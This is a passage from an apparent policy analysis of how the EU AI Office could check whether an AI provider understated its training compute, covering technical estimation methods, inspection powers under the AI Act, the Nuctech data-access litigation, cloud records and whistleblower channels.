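Once evaluators have confirmed P, the provider's figure stands only if the model processed no more than about 12.8 trillion tokens.

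#### Counting the tokens

A model's parameter count is a very poor guide to the number of tokens it was trained on. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, fifty times as many. Neither model's weights contain the token total.

Training code and its settings are more informative. They usually include the tokens per step and the planned number of steps, although a run can stop early or continue beyond the plan. It is unclear whether "source code" in Article 92 includes the code that trained the model or only the code that runs it. The wider meaning seems more likely because the first ground for an evaluation covers compliance with the duty to document training.

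Evaluators could use the training code to test the disputed utilisation rate. A rate of 30% means each H100 processed about 490 tokens a second during the run, and 49% means about 810. If the provider's own code reaches 800 on a few dozen H100s, the provider has to explain why the full run was so much slower. It may have a good explanation, since ten thousand chips spend more time exchanging data than a few dozen do, and large runs stop when hardware fails. A small test therefore gives something close to an upper limit on the real run's average speed.

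Copies of the model saved during training would allow a stricter test. At 10 million tokens per step, a provider that ran 2.1 million steps but claims 1.28 million has to hide 820,000 steps in the series of copies, perhaps by relabelling the copies so that every 1,000 claimed steps cover about 1,640 real ones. An evaluator could load one copy, train it for 1,000 steps on the same data with the same settings, and compare the result with the copy labelled 1,000 steps later. Small numerical differences between machines would prevent an exact match, but the gap should be much larger if the evaluator's model had missed 640 steps.

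The replay would take 1,000 chips about three and a half hours at the speed the Office suspects. It also needs the original data in the original order, which the provider may no longer have, and it covers only the steps between the copies the provider has kept.

#### Sparse models

Counting every parameter in a sparse (mixture-of-experts) model overstates its training compute. If a model has 400 billion parameters and activates 100 billion per token, training it on 21 trillion tokens takes 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, but a calculation from the full parameter count gives 5 × 10^25. An evaluator can read the number of parameter groups, or "experts", from the dimensions of the weight tables. The number activated for each token is set in the code, and the evaluator can confirm it by running the model.

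In the worked case, an evaluator with the weights and the code could see within a day or so that the model uses all 100 billion of its parameters per token. That would rule out one of the provider's two possible explanations, that the model used only about 61 billion, and leave only the value of D in dispute.

#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own better answers, changes the values of the weights but not their number. An evaluator cannot tell from the weights how many answers the model generated during training.

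The missing compute can decide the model's class. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model processed 15 trillion tokens in pre-training, which cost 9 × 10^24 FLOP. In reinforcement learning it generated 5 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter each, and then trained on a tenth of them:

2 × (100 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 1 × 10^24 FLOP

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (0.5 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold, but an evaluator who replayed every step of pre-training would count only 9 × 10^24. Developers also often generate answers on different chips from the ones they train on, so even complete logs from the main cluster could miss most of the compute beyond pre-training.

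#### Distilled models and discarded runs

An evaluator might notice from a small model's answers that its developer distilled it from a larger one, since such models tend to share phrasing and mistakes. The answers would not show how much private training text the larger model generated, which is the part that counts toward the compute total. The generation logs come from the larger model, and the Commission cannot order access to that model if nobody has placed it on the EU market. The Commission could still use Article 91 to ask the small model's provider for the number of tokens generated.

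Neither discarded runs nor the separate runs behind a merged model leave any trace in the finished weights, although the runs behind a merged model do count toward the compute figure. For both, employee-level access would help mainly by letting an evaluator search the scheduler's history for large jobs that the provider left off its list.

### Working back from the model's quality

Another approach needs no records. A model's performance improves with training compute, so an evaluator can measure that performance and estimate how much compute it probably took.

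Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from benchmark scores are off by an average factor of 2.2. An error of up to that size could turn a true total of 1.26 × 10^25 into an estimate anywhere from 5.7 × 10^24 to 2.8 × 10^25. The provider's figure of 7.7 × 10^24 falls within that range.

Access to the weights allows a finer measurement, the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. In 2022 DeepMind researchers fitted a formula for it, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, to a large set of training runs:

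L = 1.69 + 406.4 / P^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For a model with 100 billion parameters, the predicted loss is 1.852 after 12.8 trillion tokens and 1.840 after 21 trillion, a difference of about 0.6%. To tell the two claims apart, an evaluator would have to predict this company's loss more precisely than that. The constants used in the prediction come from much shorter runs with DeepMind's data and methods, and another company's cleaner data could easily shift the loss by more than 0.6%.

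Evaluation would work much better for detecting a gross understatement of compute than a small one. If a model reportedly trained on 5 × 10^24 FLOP performs like models trained on 10^26 FLOP, the discrepancy needs an explanation, though the provider may be able to truthfully cite distillation.

### Who would do the work

The AI Office's AI Safety unit is responsible for evaluating the most capable models. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) put the unit at 36 people just before the enforcement powers began. In a parliamentary reply reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*, Commissioner Virkkunen said the unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", and the whole Office had more than 140. The New York Times still counted about 40 in September, according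 to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

The Office has struggled to grow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. Virkkunen's 2026 figure was still well below that. In November 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported plans for 53 more posts, but these were for centralised enforcement of the Act and a regulatory sandbox, not specifically for work on models.

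Critics think the Office is too small for its task. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act started with more staff and years of experience in competition cases. It also reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In May 2026 five members of the European Parliament from several political groups wrote to the Commission that the Office's resources did not appear to match its tasks. One of them, Axel Voss, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

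In a compute dispute, total headcount matters less than having a few engineers who have run large training jobs. They could do the parameter count and the throughput test within weeks. The headcount figures don't show whether the unit has such engineers. Its strength in cybersecurity would help with reading logs and spotting altered ones, but less with judging whether 30% utilisation is plausible for a given network of chips.

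The Office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, who will support the assessment of general-purpose models, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. The post was still vacant in 2025. Abate is a professor of verification and control who works on mathematical methods for checking how systems behave.

#### Outside experts

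The Commission can bring in independent experts under Articles 3 and 4 of the Implementing Regulation. It can choose them through a call for applications, from a standing list that it draws up after such a call, directly from the scientific panel, or under the EU's procurement rules. When it assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

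Both sides criticised the draft of these rules. CCIA Europe opposed appointing evaluators directly from the panel, since members who raise an alarm about a model might then evaluate it. It also feared that one expert could see the secrets of several competitors. Uuk thought the independence test was too weak. The European Medicines Agency checks whether its experts have worked in industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority has its experts declare their interests from the past five.

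The final text meets some of these complaints. Experts must declare their interests, providers may submit reasoned objections, and the Commission may dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt. But the text still allows direct appointments from the panel and does not bar experts from working for several competitors.

The people best able to audit a 10,000-chip run have mostly learned the work at the companies the Office supervises. A strict ban on past ties would exclude many of them, so Uuk proposed admitting people straight from industry until August 2028. Under the final rules, the Commission only has to take a recent contract into account, so it could appoint an engineer who left a developer last year. If it did so in a dispute with a rival of that developer, the rival would almost certainly object.

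The Next Web reports that in the months before August 2026, the Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission can now order access and fine a provider that refuses.

The Office is meanwhile exploring deeper access through "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a workshop on the subject in January 2027. Its examples of what evaluators might see include training data, internal deployment logs, incident records and advance notice of new training methods. The list omits scheduler logs and compute records, but it is only illustrative and participants may propose additions.

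## Inspecting premises and data centres

The AI Office has no power to visit a data centre, copy the scheduler's records or question the engineers who ran the job to check a model, even if it doubts the provider's compute figure. Since July 2026 it has been able to inspect companies over certain AI *systems*, the finished products that people use, but it can enter premises only inside the EU.

### No right of entry for models

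Articles 91 to 93, which contain the Commission's main powers over model providers, don't mention premises. Even if an evaluator gets an account on the provider's systems under Article 92, the provider doesn't have to let anyone into its buildings.

The Commission would probably fail in court if it relied on Article 89 to justify an unannounced visit. The article allows the AI Office to take "the necessary actions" to monitor providers of models, which might include such visits. But in *Hoechst* (1989), a case about a Commission search of a German chemical company, the Court of Justice held that public authorities need a legal basis to intervene in a company's private activities. EU competition law and the Digital Services Act both give the Commission an express right to enter business premises. The legislature gave the AI Office a similar right in 2026, but only for systems, so it is hard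 to argue that the Act already implied one for models.

A provider can still invite officials to inspect its premises. If the company with 10,000 H100 chips really did average 30% utilisation, it might rather host inspectors in its control room for two days than answer letters for a year.

### Which systems the AI Office can inspect

The Digital Omnibus on AI introduced the right of entry and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus rewrote Article 75, on who supervises AI systems, and added Article 75a, on how the AI Office supervises them.

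National authorities supervise most AI systems. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises

- systems built on a general-purpose AI model, if the same provider or another company in the same undertaking (roughly, the same corporate group) developed both;
- systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act.

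Exceptions to the first group include systems related to regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, and systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

OpenAI's ChatGPT belongs in the first group because OpenAI develops both the chatbot and the models behind it. The app that the Seoul firm sells in Spain does not, because an American company made the model, so the Spanish authorities would normally supervise the app. If a developer only publishes weights and has no product of its own, the AI Office has no system to inspect. This could be the case for several of the open models whose compute is hardest to check.

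### What inspectors may do

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* reproduces the new article. The AI Office can act on its own initiative or after a complaint, and it can inspect before it opens a formal investigation. It must tell the national authority beforehand. It must also tell the provider the subject and purpose of the inspection, the possible fines and the right to go to the Court of Justice, but only when the inspection takes place. Article 75a draws on the Market Surveillance Regulation, (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks, which allows unannounced inspections.

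During an inspection, officials may

- enter the company's business premises, land or property in the Union;
- examine books, data and other material, whatever medium holds them;
- take copies or extracts;
- ask staff or representatives for explanations and record the answers;
- seal premises, books or records for as long as the inspection requires.

Copying would be the most useful of these powers for checking a compute claim, because a copy of the whole scheduler database also includes jobs that the provider left off its list. Questioning staff could help too. For example, the engineer who set up the throughput monitoring could probably explain quickly whether the 30% was measured or assumed. The AI Office may also bring outside experts and auditors, which would help if its own staff have never run a cluster of that size.

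If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must assist the AI Office and, where appropriate, call in the police. In countries that require a court's permission for a search, the AI Office must apply for it. It may also apply as a precaution. The national judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive and may ask why the AI Office suspects an infringement and how serious it is. But the judge may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file. Only the EU courts can review the legality of the decision to inspect.

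Unlike Article 91, Article 75a also lets the AI Office order a company to keep all the data and documents that the Office considers necessary to assess compliance with the Act. Such an order takes very little effort and no travel, so if a provider deletes its logs every few months, an order could be more useful than a search. But the AI Office can issue one only when supervising the systems listed in Article 75.

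The new article also defines a "simple request" for information as one that a company may ignore, though any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. The August 2026 letters about models had the words "simple request" in their title, so their recipients have one more reason to say they thought a reply was voluntary.

### How the legislature arrived at this text

The Commission's proposal gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems and left the details to a later Commission implementing act. The governments in the Council put the details in the law instead. Cyprus, which chaired the Council's work in early 2026, wrote two compromise drafts. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* describes the main changes between them. The first draft required the AI Office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable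 suspicion, while the second only allowed it to. The second draft also gave inspectors powers comparable to those in competition law.

Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a working paper with remarks from 21 governments, shows that the February draft already limited entry to premises "located in the Union". Most of the governments' objections concerned the division of work between Brussels and national authorities. Estonia doubted that exclusive EU supervision was compatible with the principle that the EU should act only where member states can't. Malta wanted the AI Office to ask national authorities for inspections only when it had reason to believe that a company was breaking the rules, a condition that the final law omits. The Czech Republic wanted the law to state whether inspectors could enter private homes.

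Austria objected to the method. It suggested that the AI Office use the inspection powers in the Market Surveillance Regulation, which it thought part of the new text would unduly limit. The difference matters for rented data centres because the older regulation lets an authority enter any premises that a company *uses* for its business, while Article 75a covers the premises *of* the company.

Governments did not propose allowing entry to premises outside the EU in their comments on that clause. This is unsurprising, since they were debating how much power to give the EU within their own borders.

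Between February and July, in later Council drafts or in talks with the European Parliament, negotiators added the power to seal premises and a rule on how the AI Office may use the information it collects. They also dropped the words "announced or unannounced", although the reference to the Market Surveillance Regulation has much the same effect. The February draft gave the AI Office the general powers of a market surveillance authority "save where" the new articles defined a power in more detail. Recital 33 of the final version, which *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces, sets a similar limit. Under it, the AI Office may not use a general power to get round the limits on a related power that the law defines specifically.

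### Why compute is hard to reach through a system

The legislature deliberately separated the supervision of models from that of systems. Under recital 31, the Commission supervises models on the basis of Article 88 and systems on the basis of Article 75. The inspection powers in Article 75a apply only to the supervision of systems. The duties to document a model's compute and to notify the Commission above 10^25 FLOP fall under the supervision of models, so the AI Office can't order an inspection to find out whether a provider should have notified the Commission.

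To examine training records during an on-site inspection of a chatbot, inspectors would need to link those records to a rule that applies to the chatbot. For most chatbots in December 2026, the relevant rules are the bans on certain practices and the transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content. A provider can comply with or break any of these rules at any level of training compute, so an inspector would have trouble explaining why the scheduler logs were relevant.

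The link will become stronger when providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have to keep technical documentation under Annex IV to the Act. This documentation must describe the computational resources used to develop, train, test and validate the system. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the kinds of high-risk system that the AI Office is likely to supervise. From then on, an inspector checking the documentation for a recruitment tool built on the provider's own model will have a legitimate reason to ask about compute. It is less clear whether the inspector could ask about the original pre-training run, because the provider could argue that Annex IV covers only the work of turning the model into a recruitment tool.

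### Using what inspectors find against the model

Under Article 75a(8), the AI Office may use information from an inspection "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which means the whole AI Act, including its chapter on models. Read literally, the rule lets officials who inspected a system pass a training log to colleagues checking the model's compute figure.

Other parts of the law support the literal reading. Under Recital 32, the Commission needs the company's agreement before it uses information collected under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse. The legislature wrote no similar barrier between systems and models. The law also allows information to pass in the other direction, from models to systems. Under Article 75(3), a national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office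 to obtain it, and the Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

A provider would reply that the AI Office has to state the purpose of each inspection and keep to it, a principle the EU courts have enforced in competition cases. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not use information from an inspection for a purpose not stated in its inspection decision, but may open a new inquiry to verify something it found by chance. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Commission had told its inspectors about a separate suspicion before they searched the German railway company over another. They found documents about the separate suspicion, and the Commission ordered two more inspections. The Court annulled the decisions ordering them because the inspectors had not found the documents by chance.

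The AI Office could probably still use a training log that it found unexpectedly in files about a chatbot. Its safest course would be to send the provider an Article 91 request that names the log precisely, which would make it hard for the provider to deny having it. But if the Office had already been arguing with that provider about 30% utilisation for six months, a judge might doubt that it found the log by accident.

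### Reading foreign data from an EU office

Inspectors may enter only premises that are in the Union and belong to "the operator concerned". They therefore cannot enter a data centre in Texas. They may also be unable to enter a Finnish data centre where an American developer rents chips from a cloud company, because the building belongs to the cloud company. Recital 33 would be an obstacle if the AI Office tried to rely on the wider wording in the Market Surveillance Regulation instead.

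In the worked case, the AI Office would gain little from inspecting the data centre. Inspectors there would see 10,000 H100s but not how heavily the chips were used last spring. That information is in the logs, which anyone with the right login can read from anywhere. So it matters much more whether officials in an EU office can examine data that a company stores abroad.

The wording of Article 75a may allow inspectors to obtain data stored outside the EU. The article limits the right to enter premises to those "located in the Union", but does not apply that limit to the rights to examine and copy data. It also allows remote inspections without specifying where the data must be. On this reading, an inspector in a company's Dublin office could ask an employee to log in to a cluster in Texas and export the job records.

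A provider could argue that if the legislature had meant inspectors to reach servers on another continent, it would have said so more clearly. The Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets the Commission investigate whether money from non-EU governments distorts competition in the EU, gives inspectors access to information "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection". Article 75a does not contain those words. Many foreign developers also have only sales, legal and policy staff in the EU, whose accounts may not give access to a training cluster.

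### The Nuctech case

The closest precedent comes from the Foreign Subsidies Regulation. In April 2024 the Commission carried out its first surprise inspections under the regulation, at the Dutch and Polish subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, as A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* notes. The officials asked for the mailboxes of several employees there. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Court order highlights the European Commission's extensive dawn raid powers* (2024), Nuctech refused access, saying that all of these employees were Chinese citizens and that their emails were on the parent company's servers in China. The Commission told it to place a legal hold on the mailboxes to prevent their deletion, and repeated its demand for access after the inspection.

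Companies that hinder an inspection can be fined up to 1% of annual turnover, with further payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for foreign subsidies*. Nuctech's subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court to annul the inspection decision and to suspend the Commission's demands until the court ruled.

The president of the General Court refused the suspension on 12 August 2024. The Polish version of the official notice, the EU General Court's *Postanowienie prezesa Sądu z dnia 12 sierpnia 2024 r* (2024), lists a lack of urgency, the lack of a prima facie case and the balance of interests. According to a Lexis+ note, the judge examined the substance of two of Nuctech's arguments: that the Commission had breached international law by demanding documents from servers in China, and that obeying would force Nuctech to break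 Chinese law. On the first, the judge observed that the Commission commonly addresses inspection decisions to companies incorporated outside the EU but operating in it.

Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024) concludes from the order that the Commission may request information from non-EU companies to assess whether they have broken EU law. The firm expects this to matter for competition law, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. It also notes that the judge had seen no evidence that the European subsidiaries could not access the data in China.

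Nuctech appealed and lost. The Court of Justice published its order on 28 March 2025, and MLex's *Nuctech loses interim case at EU Court of Justice against subsidy raid* (2025) reports that the company had failed to show an urgent need for suspension. Nuctech told Reuters that it accepted the decision "with disappointment but respect". The order is the latest ruling in the case, but because the appeal was decided on urgency, it did not settle whether the Commission may demand data from China.

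An enlarged panel of the General Court heard the main action on 14 April 2026, by which time the dispute had narrowed to 21 mailboxes. Nuctech's lawyers, in VBB's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026), say the central question is whether data on a parent company's servers in China is "accessible" to its EU subsidiaries. They add that the company had archived the mailboxes before it had any reason to expect an investigation. According to Crofts (2026), in *Nuctech’s IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands*, the hearing also dealt with how companies arrange their computer systems. Nuctech defended its freedom to decide where its data is stored and who can open it. The Commission's lawyers answered that companies active in Europe must not hinder the enforcement of its rules.

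A month later, on 15 May 2026, China's Ministry of Justice declared the EU's measures against Nuctech an improper exercise of jurisdiction outside the EU's borders and forbade any organisation or individual to carry them out or help to do so. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026) translates the announcement and describes it as the first real use of regulations that had taken effect a little over a month earlier. MLex's *China blocks compliance with EU Nuctech probe in data-sovereignty push* (2026) calls the order Beijing's strongest assertion yet of data sovereignty against foreign regulators. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* reports that the court case and the Commission's investigation were both still open after the order. The General Court does not appear to have given its judgment by December 2026.

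#### What the case means for training logs

The 2024 order supports, in principle, the AI Office's access to data stored outside the EU. If the Commission may require a Polish subsidiary to produce emails from a server in China, there seems to be little reason why it could not require a scheduler log stored in Texas. The legal hold on the mailboxes also resembles the retention orders in Article 75a, so if the General Court upholds it, the AI Office will have a good argument that it can order a company to preserve logs stored outside the EU.

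The facts of a compute dispute would be less favourable to the AI Office, though. The mailboxes in the Nuctech case belonged to people who worked at the inspected offices, whereas training logs belong to a parent company's engineers. A developer could also supply the evidence that was missing in 2024 by producing access lists to show that nobody in Dublin has ever been able to open the logs.

If the General Court rules for the Commission because of the word "accessible" in the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, the AI Office cannot simply rely on that ruling, since Article 75a lacks the word. A ruling based on a general duty to cooperate with inspections would be much easier to apply to Article 75a. If Nuctech wins because it is free to organise its own systems, foreign developers will have a clear incentive to deny their European staff access to the clusters.

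Even with a favourable judgment, the AI Office would still have to be inspecting a system. It would need a reason connected with the chatbot or the recruitment tool before it could ask the Dublin employee to log in.

### EU laws that allow inspections abroad

Some EU laws let officials inspect premises outside the EU if the company consents and the host government, once notified, does not object. Examples include Article 15 of the Foreign Subsidies Regulation and Article 36 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which protects banks and other financial firms against failures in their technology.

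| Law | Whom or what it supervises | Entry in the EU | Entry outside the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | General-purpose AI models | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 75a | Certain AI systems | Yes | No |
| Foreign Subsidies Regulation | Companies that may benefit from foreign subsidies | Yes | With consent and no objection |
| DORA | Critical technology suppliers to financial firms | Yes | With consent and no objection |

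DORA is the more interesting model for compute, because it was written for data centres and cloud services. An EU financial supervisor can inspect a supplier's premises in a third country if it can't achieve its aims through the supplier's EU subsidiary or at its EU sites. The visit must be necessary and directly related to services for financial firms in the EU. In November 2025 the supervisors published their first list of critical suppliers, which includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three rent out the kind of chips that developers use for training. EU supervisors could therefore, in principle, inspect a data centre in Virginia to check how a cloud company protects a bank's records, but not to find out how long an AI developer had rented chips there.

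Neither clause seems to have led to a publicly reported inspection outside the EU. In the Nuctech case, the Commission went to the European subsidiaries and demanded the data from there. Visiting the parent company would have required the Chinese government's agreement, and that government has since ordered everyone not to cooperate.

The same formula, in which the firm must agree and the government must not object, has a much longer record in trade law. When the Commission investigates whether foreign companies are selling goods in the EU at unfairly low prices, its officials visit exporters' factories, including many in China, and check the companies' reported figures against their accounts. Firms have a strong reason to agree, because the Commission can otherwise decide the case on whatever facts it has. Geopolitechs recounts how, in an investigation of coated paper around 2010, Chinese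 banks withheld loan documents and the Commission substituted much higher interest rates from elsewhere.

Trade officials who visit a factory do almost the same job that the AI Office would need to do at a data centre, since they check a self-reported number against the records behind it. A clause in the AI Act allowing similar visits would be most useful with American developers that wanted to clear up a doubt about a model near the threshold. It would do little against a company that meant to deceive, which could refuse the visit, or against a Chinese developer whose government objected. Without such a clause, a visit to a data centre in Texas depends on an informal invitation from the company, and the Commission would still have to make sure that the US government did not object.

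## Evidence that does not come from the provider

Inspectors can't enter a data centre outside the EU, and the AI Office's powers over models give it only what the provider sends or opens up. To test a compute figure independently, the Office needs information from someone else, such as a cloud company, a researcher, an employee, a customer or a foreign authority. Erben and colleagues survey most of these options in their October 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, which focuses on providers that report too little compute or keep a large training run secret.

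### Comparing two estimates of one run

The easiest check is to compare the hardware-based estimate with the one calculated from parameters and tokens. The AI Office can do this wherever the model was trained, because Article 91 lets it request the inputs to both. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference between the estimates as evidence of non-compliance.

Smaller gaps are hard to interpret, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two when the estimator has to guess some inputs. For 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had published enough to use both estimation methods, the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4, give or take 0.68. Jaime Sevilla, who co-wrote the study that made this comparison, co-founded Epoch AI, so the estimators were partly assessing their own work.

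In the worked case, the two estimates are 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP. Honest estimates could easily differ by this factor of 1.6. In such cases, the study's proposed guidance would take the harmonic mean, a type of average that leans towards the lower number. Here that is about 9.6 × 10^24, just under the threshold, whereas an ordinary average gives 1.01 × 10^25, just over it. A provider could therefore escape the strictest class by understating only one of its two estimates, so the harmonic mean is a poor choice when the provider supplies both and benefits from a low result.

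Erben and colleagues accept that this check would not detect careful fraud. It also can't reveal a secret run, because there would be no estimates to compare. They suggest comparing different providers' figures, which might expose a company that claims unusually low utilisation. But training a language model typically achieves 20% to 60% of the chips' peak speed, so a claim of 30% would not look strange.

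### Records held by cloud companies

Cloud companies collect data on their customers' workloads for billing and performance monitoring. If a customer had tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks, it probably carried out a large training run, whether or not it told the AI Office. Data traffic between the chips would indicate how hard they worked better than an invoice does. Erben and colleagues regard an estimate based on this data as an upper limit on the size of the run, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other jobs.

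A provider could evade this check by splitting its work among several cloud companies. The records are also less independent when the provider and the cloud company belong to the same group, as with Google.

The AI Office can't compel a cloud company to hand over its records, since Article 91 binds only the provider. Any new EU law to compel cloud companies would have to apply abroad, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The study suggests a voluntary route, in which the provider asks its cloud company for the records and submits them as proof. This needs no new powers, and an honest provider near the threshold would have a good reason to agree.

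Another proposal would require cloud companies to identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute, much as banks must identify their customers to prevent money laundering. The United States included a version of this in Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It covered only foreign customers of American cloud companies, so it might have revealed a Chinese developer training in Virginia but not an American one. The US Commerce Department, not the EU AI Office, would have received the reports.

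### Mapping large clusters

Regulators could keep a map of large chip clusters and their owners. Some of this information is public, such as Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. Erben and colleagues also mention reports from chip sellers, satellite images and energy tracking, but would reserve the more intrusive methods for companies suspected of persistent false reporting.

The AI Office needs no special power to read company announcements or study satellite images, but it can't require the owner of a cluster in Texas to register it. US Executive Order 14110 did require companies to report clusters, starting at a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The cluster in the worked case is a tenth of that size, so it would have gone unreported, although it could cross the EU threshold within a month.

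For bigger clusters, a map would reveal little about any one model. A cluster at the American reporting limit, running at half its peak speed, performs 10^25 operations in a little over two days, so the AI Office would know that the owner could have trained a model with systemic risk, but not whether it had. The map would be most useful for finding companies that have never contacted the Office.

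Researchers have also proposed chips that record their own activity for regulators to inspect. These records could reveal secret training runs and runs whose compute was understated, but Erben and colleagues judged in 2025 that the technology was not yet available and would need a worldwide effort by governments, chip makers and cloud companies.

### How outsiders estimate compute

Independent estimators such as Epoch AI are most accurate when the developer has published the parameter and token counts. Meta did so for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The simple formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation that allows for the length of the training texts gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

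If the developer publishes less, an estimator may have to start from reports about its hardware. According to press reports, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips. Someone who knew only that number would have to assume the rest. Erben and colleagues put the usual length of a leading training run at two to four months, and with the Commission's peak speed for the A100, their typical ranges give these totals:

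| Utilisation | 60 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 60% | 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

The highest estimate of training compute is six times the lowest, and the lowest is under the EU threshold. Estimators can narrow the range if they know the training dates or the model's size. Otherwise, they can estimate compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2.

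Erben and colleagues suggest using benchmark scores for spot checks on models that providers say are clearly below the threshold. A provider could train its model to do badly on known tests, but would then have a worse product to sell. The AI Office can use published estimates for any model, and an estimate five times the provider's figure would be a good reason to send an information request.

### Reports from people inside the company

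An employee may know things that no estimate contains, such as a large training run that the company never reported. The AI Office launched a whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026).

People can report to the AI Office anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can also answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without revealing who they are. In a compute dispute, an engineer could tell the Office what the company calls its throughput database, and the Office could then request that database by name under Article 91.

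The Office has promised to acknowledge reports within seven days and to give feedback within three months, or six at most. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that reports go to only three staff members, who need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, helped develop the tool's policies and says it cannot verify the protections in practice.

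Confidentiality may be harder to keep if the Commission opens proceedings, because the accused provider's outside lawyers and experts can then normally see the file. Under its Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, people who supply documents voluntarily agree to this access. A leaked log file could reveal its source, for example through the name of the account that exported it. The Commission may withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, but it would be safer to use the log only to draft a precise request to the provider and build the case on the reply.

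#### Staff outside the EU

An engineer in Texas can use the tool but will usually have no protection under EU law if the employer retaliates. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Koivula and Koch, whose guide appears on the Future of Life Institute's site, explain that protection depends on whether EU law governs the working relationship. Citizenship doesn't matter:

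- An engineer working in Texas under an Irish contract has protection.
- A French citizen working in California under a Californian contract does not.
- An engineer working in Paris under an American contract does, according to Koivula and Koch.

Whistleblowers covered by the directive need only reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and showed a breach. If the employer dismisses or demotes them, it has to prove that the report was not the reason. They may disclose trade secrets only if this is necessary to expose the breach and serves the public interest, and they would probably have to show why the AI Office needed a whole log rather than an extract. Protection also varies between member states, because some have transposed the directive poorly.

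Most engineers who ran a large training job abroad will have foreign contracts, so the directive doesn't protect the people whose evidence would be most valuable. AIWI points out that some Americans may get protection through the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their information would have to show that the company had materially misled its shareholders, and they would have to follow a separate procedure. An understated FLOP figure in a confidential filing to the AI Office might not qualify.

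Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*, it would protect people who report breaches of federal law, serious dangers to the public or security failures involving AI. A failure to notify the European Commission does not clearly fit any of these categories. An engineer in China would take a much greater risk, because the Data Security Law bans individuals as well as companies from giving data to foreign law enforcement bodies. Anonymity is therefore the main protection for most foreign employees.

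Koivula and Koch also find it unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a model's internal use. Even an employee with an EU contract could not be sure of protection after revealing how much compute went into an unreleased model, such as one the company had distilled into its public product.

### Complaints from companies that build on a model

Article 89(2) allows a downstream provider, a company that builds an AI system on someone else's model, to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. The Office published a form for this on 31 July 2026. The complainant must give its name, explain why it qualifies and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach.

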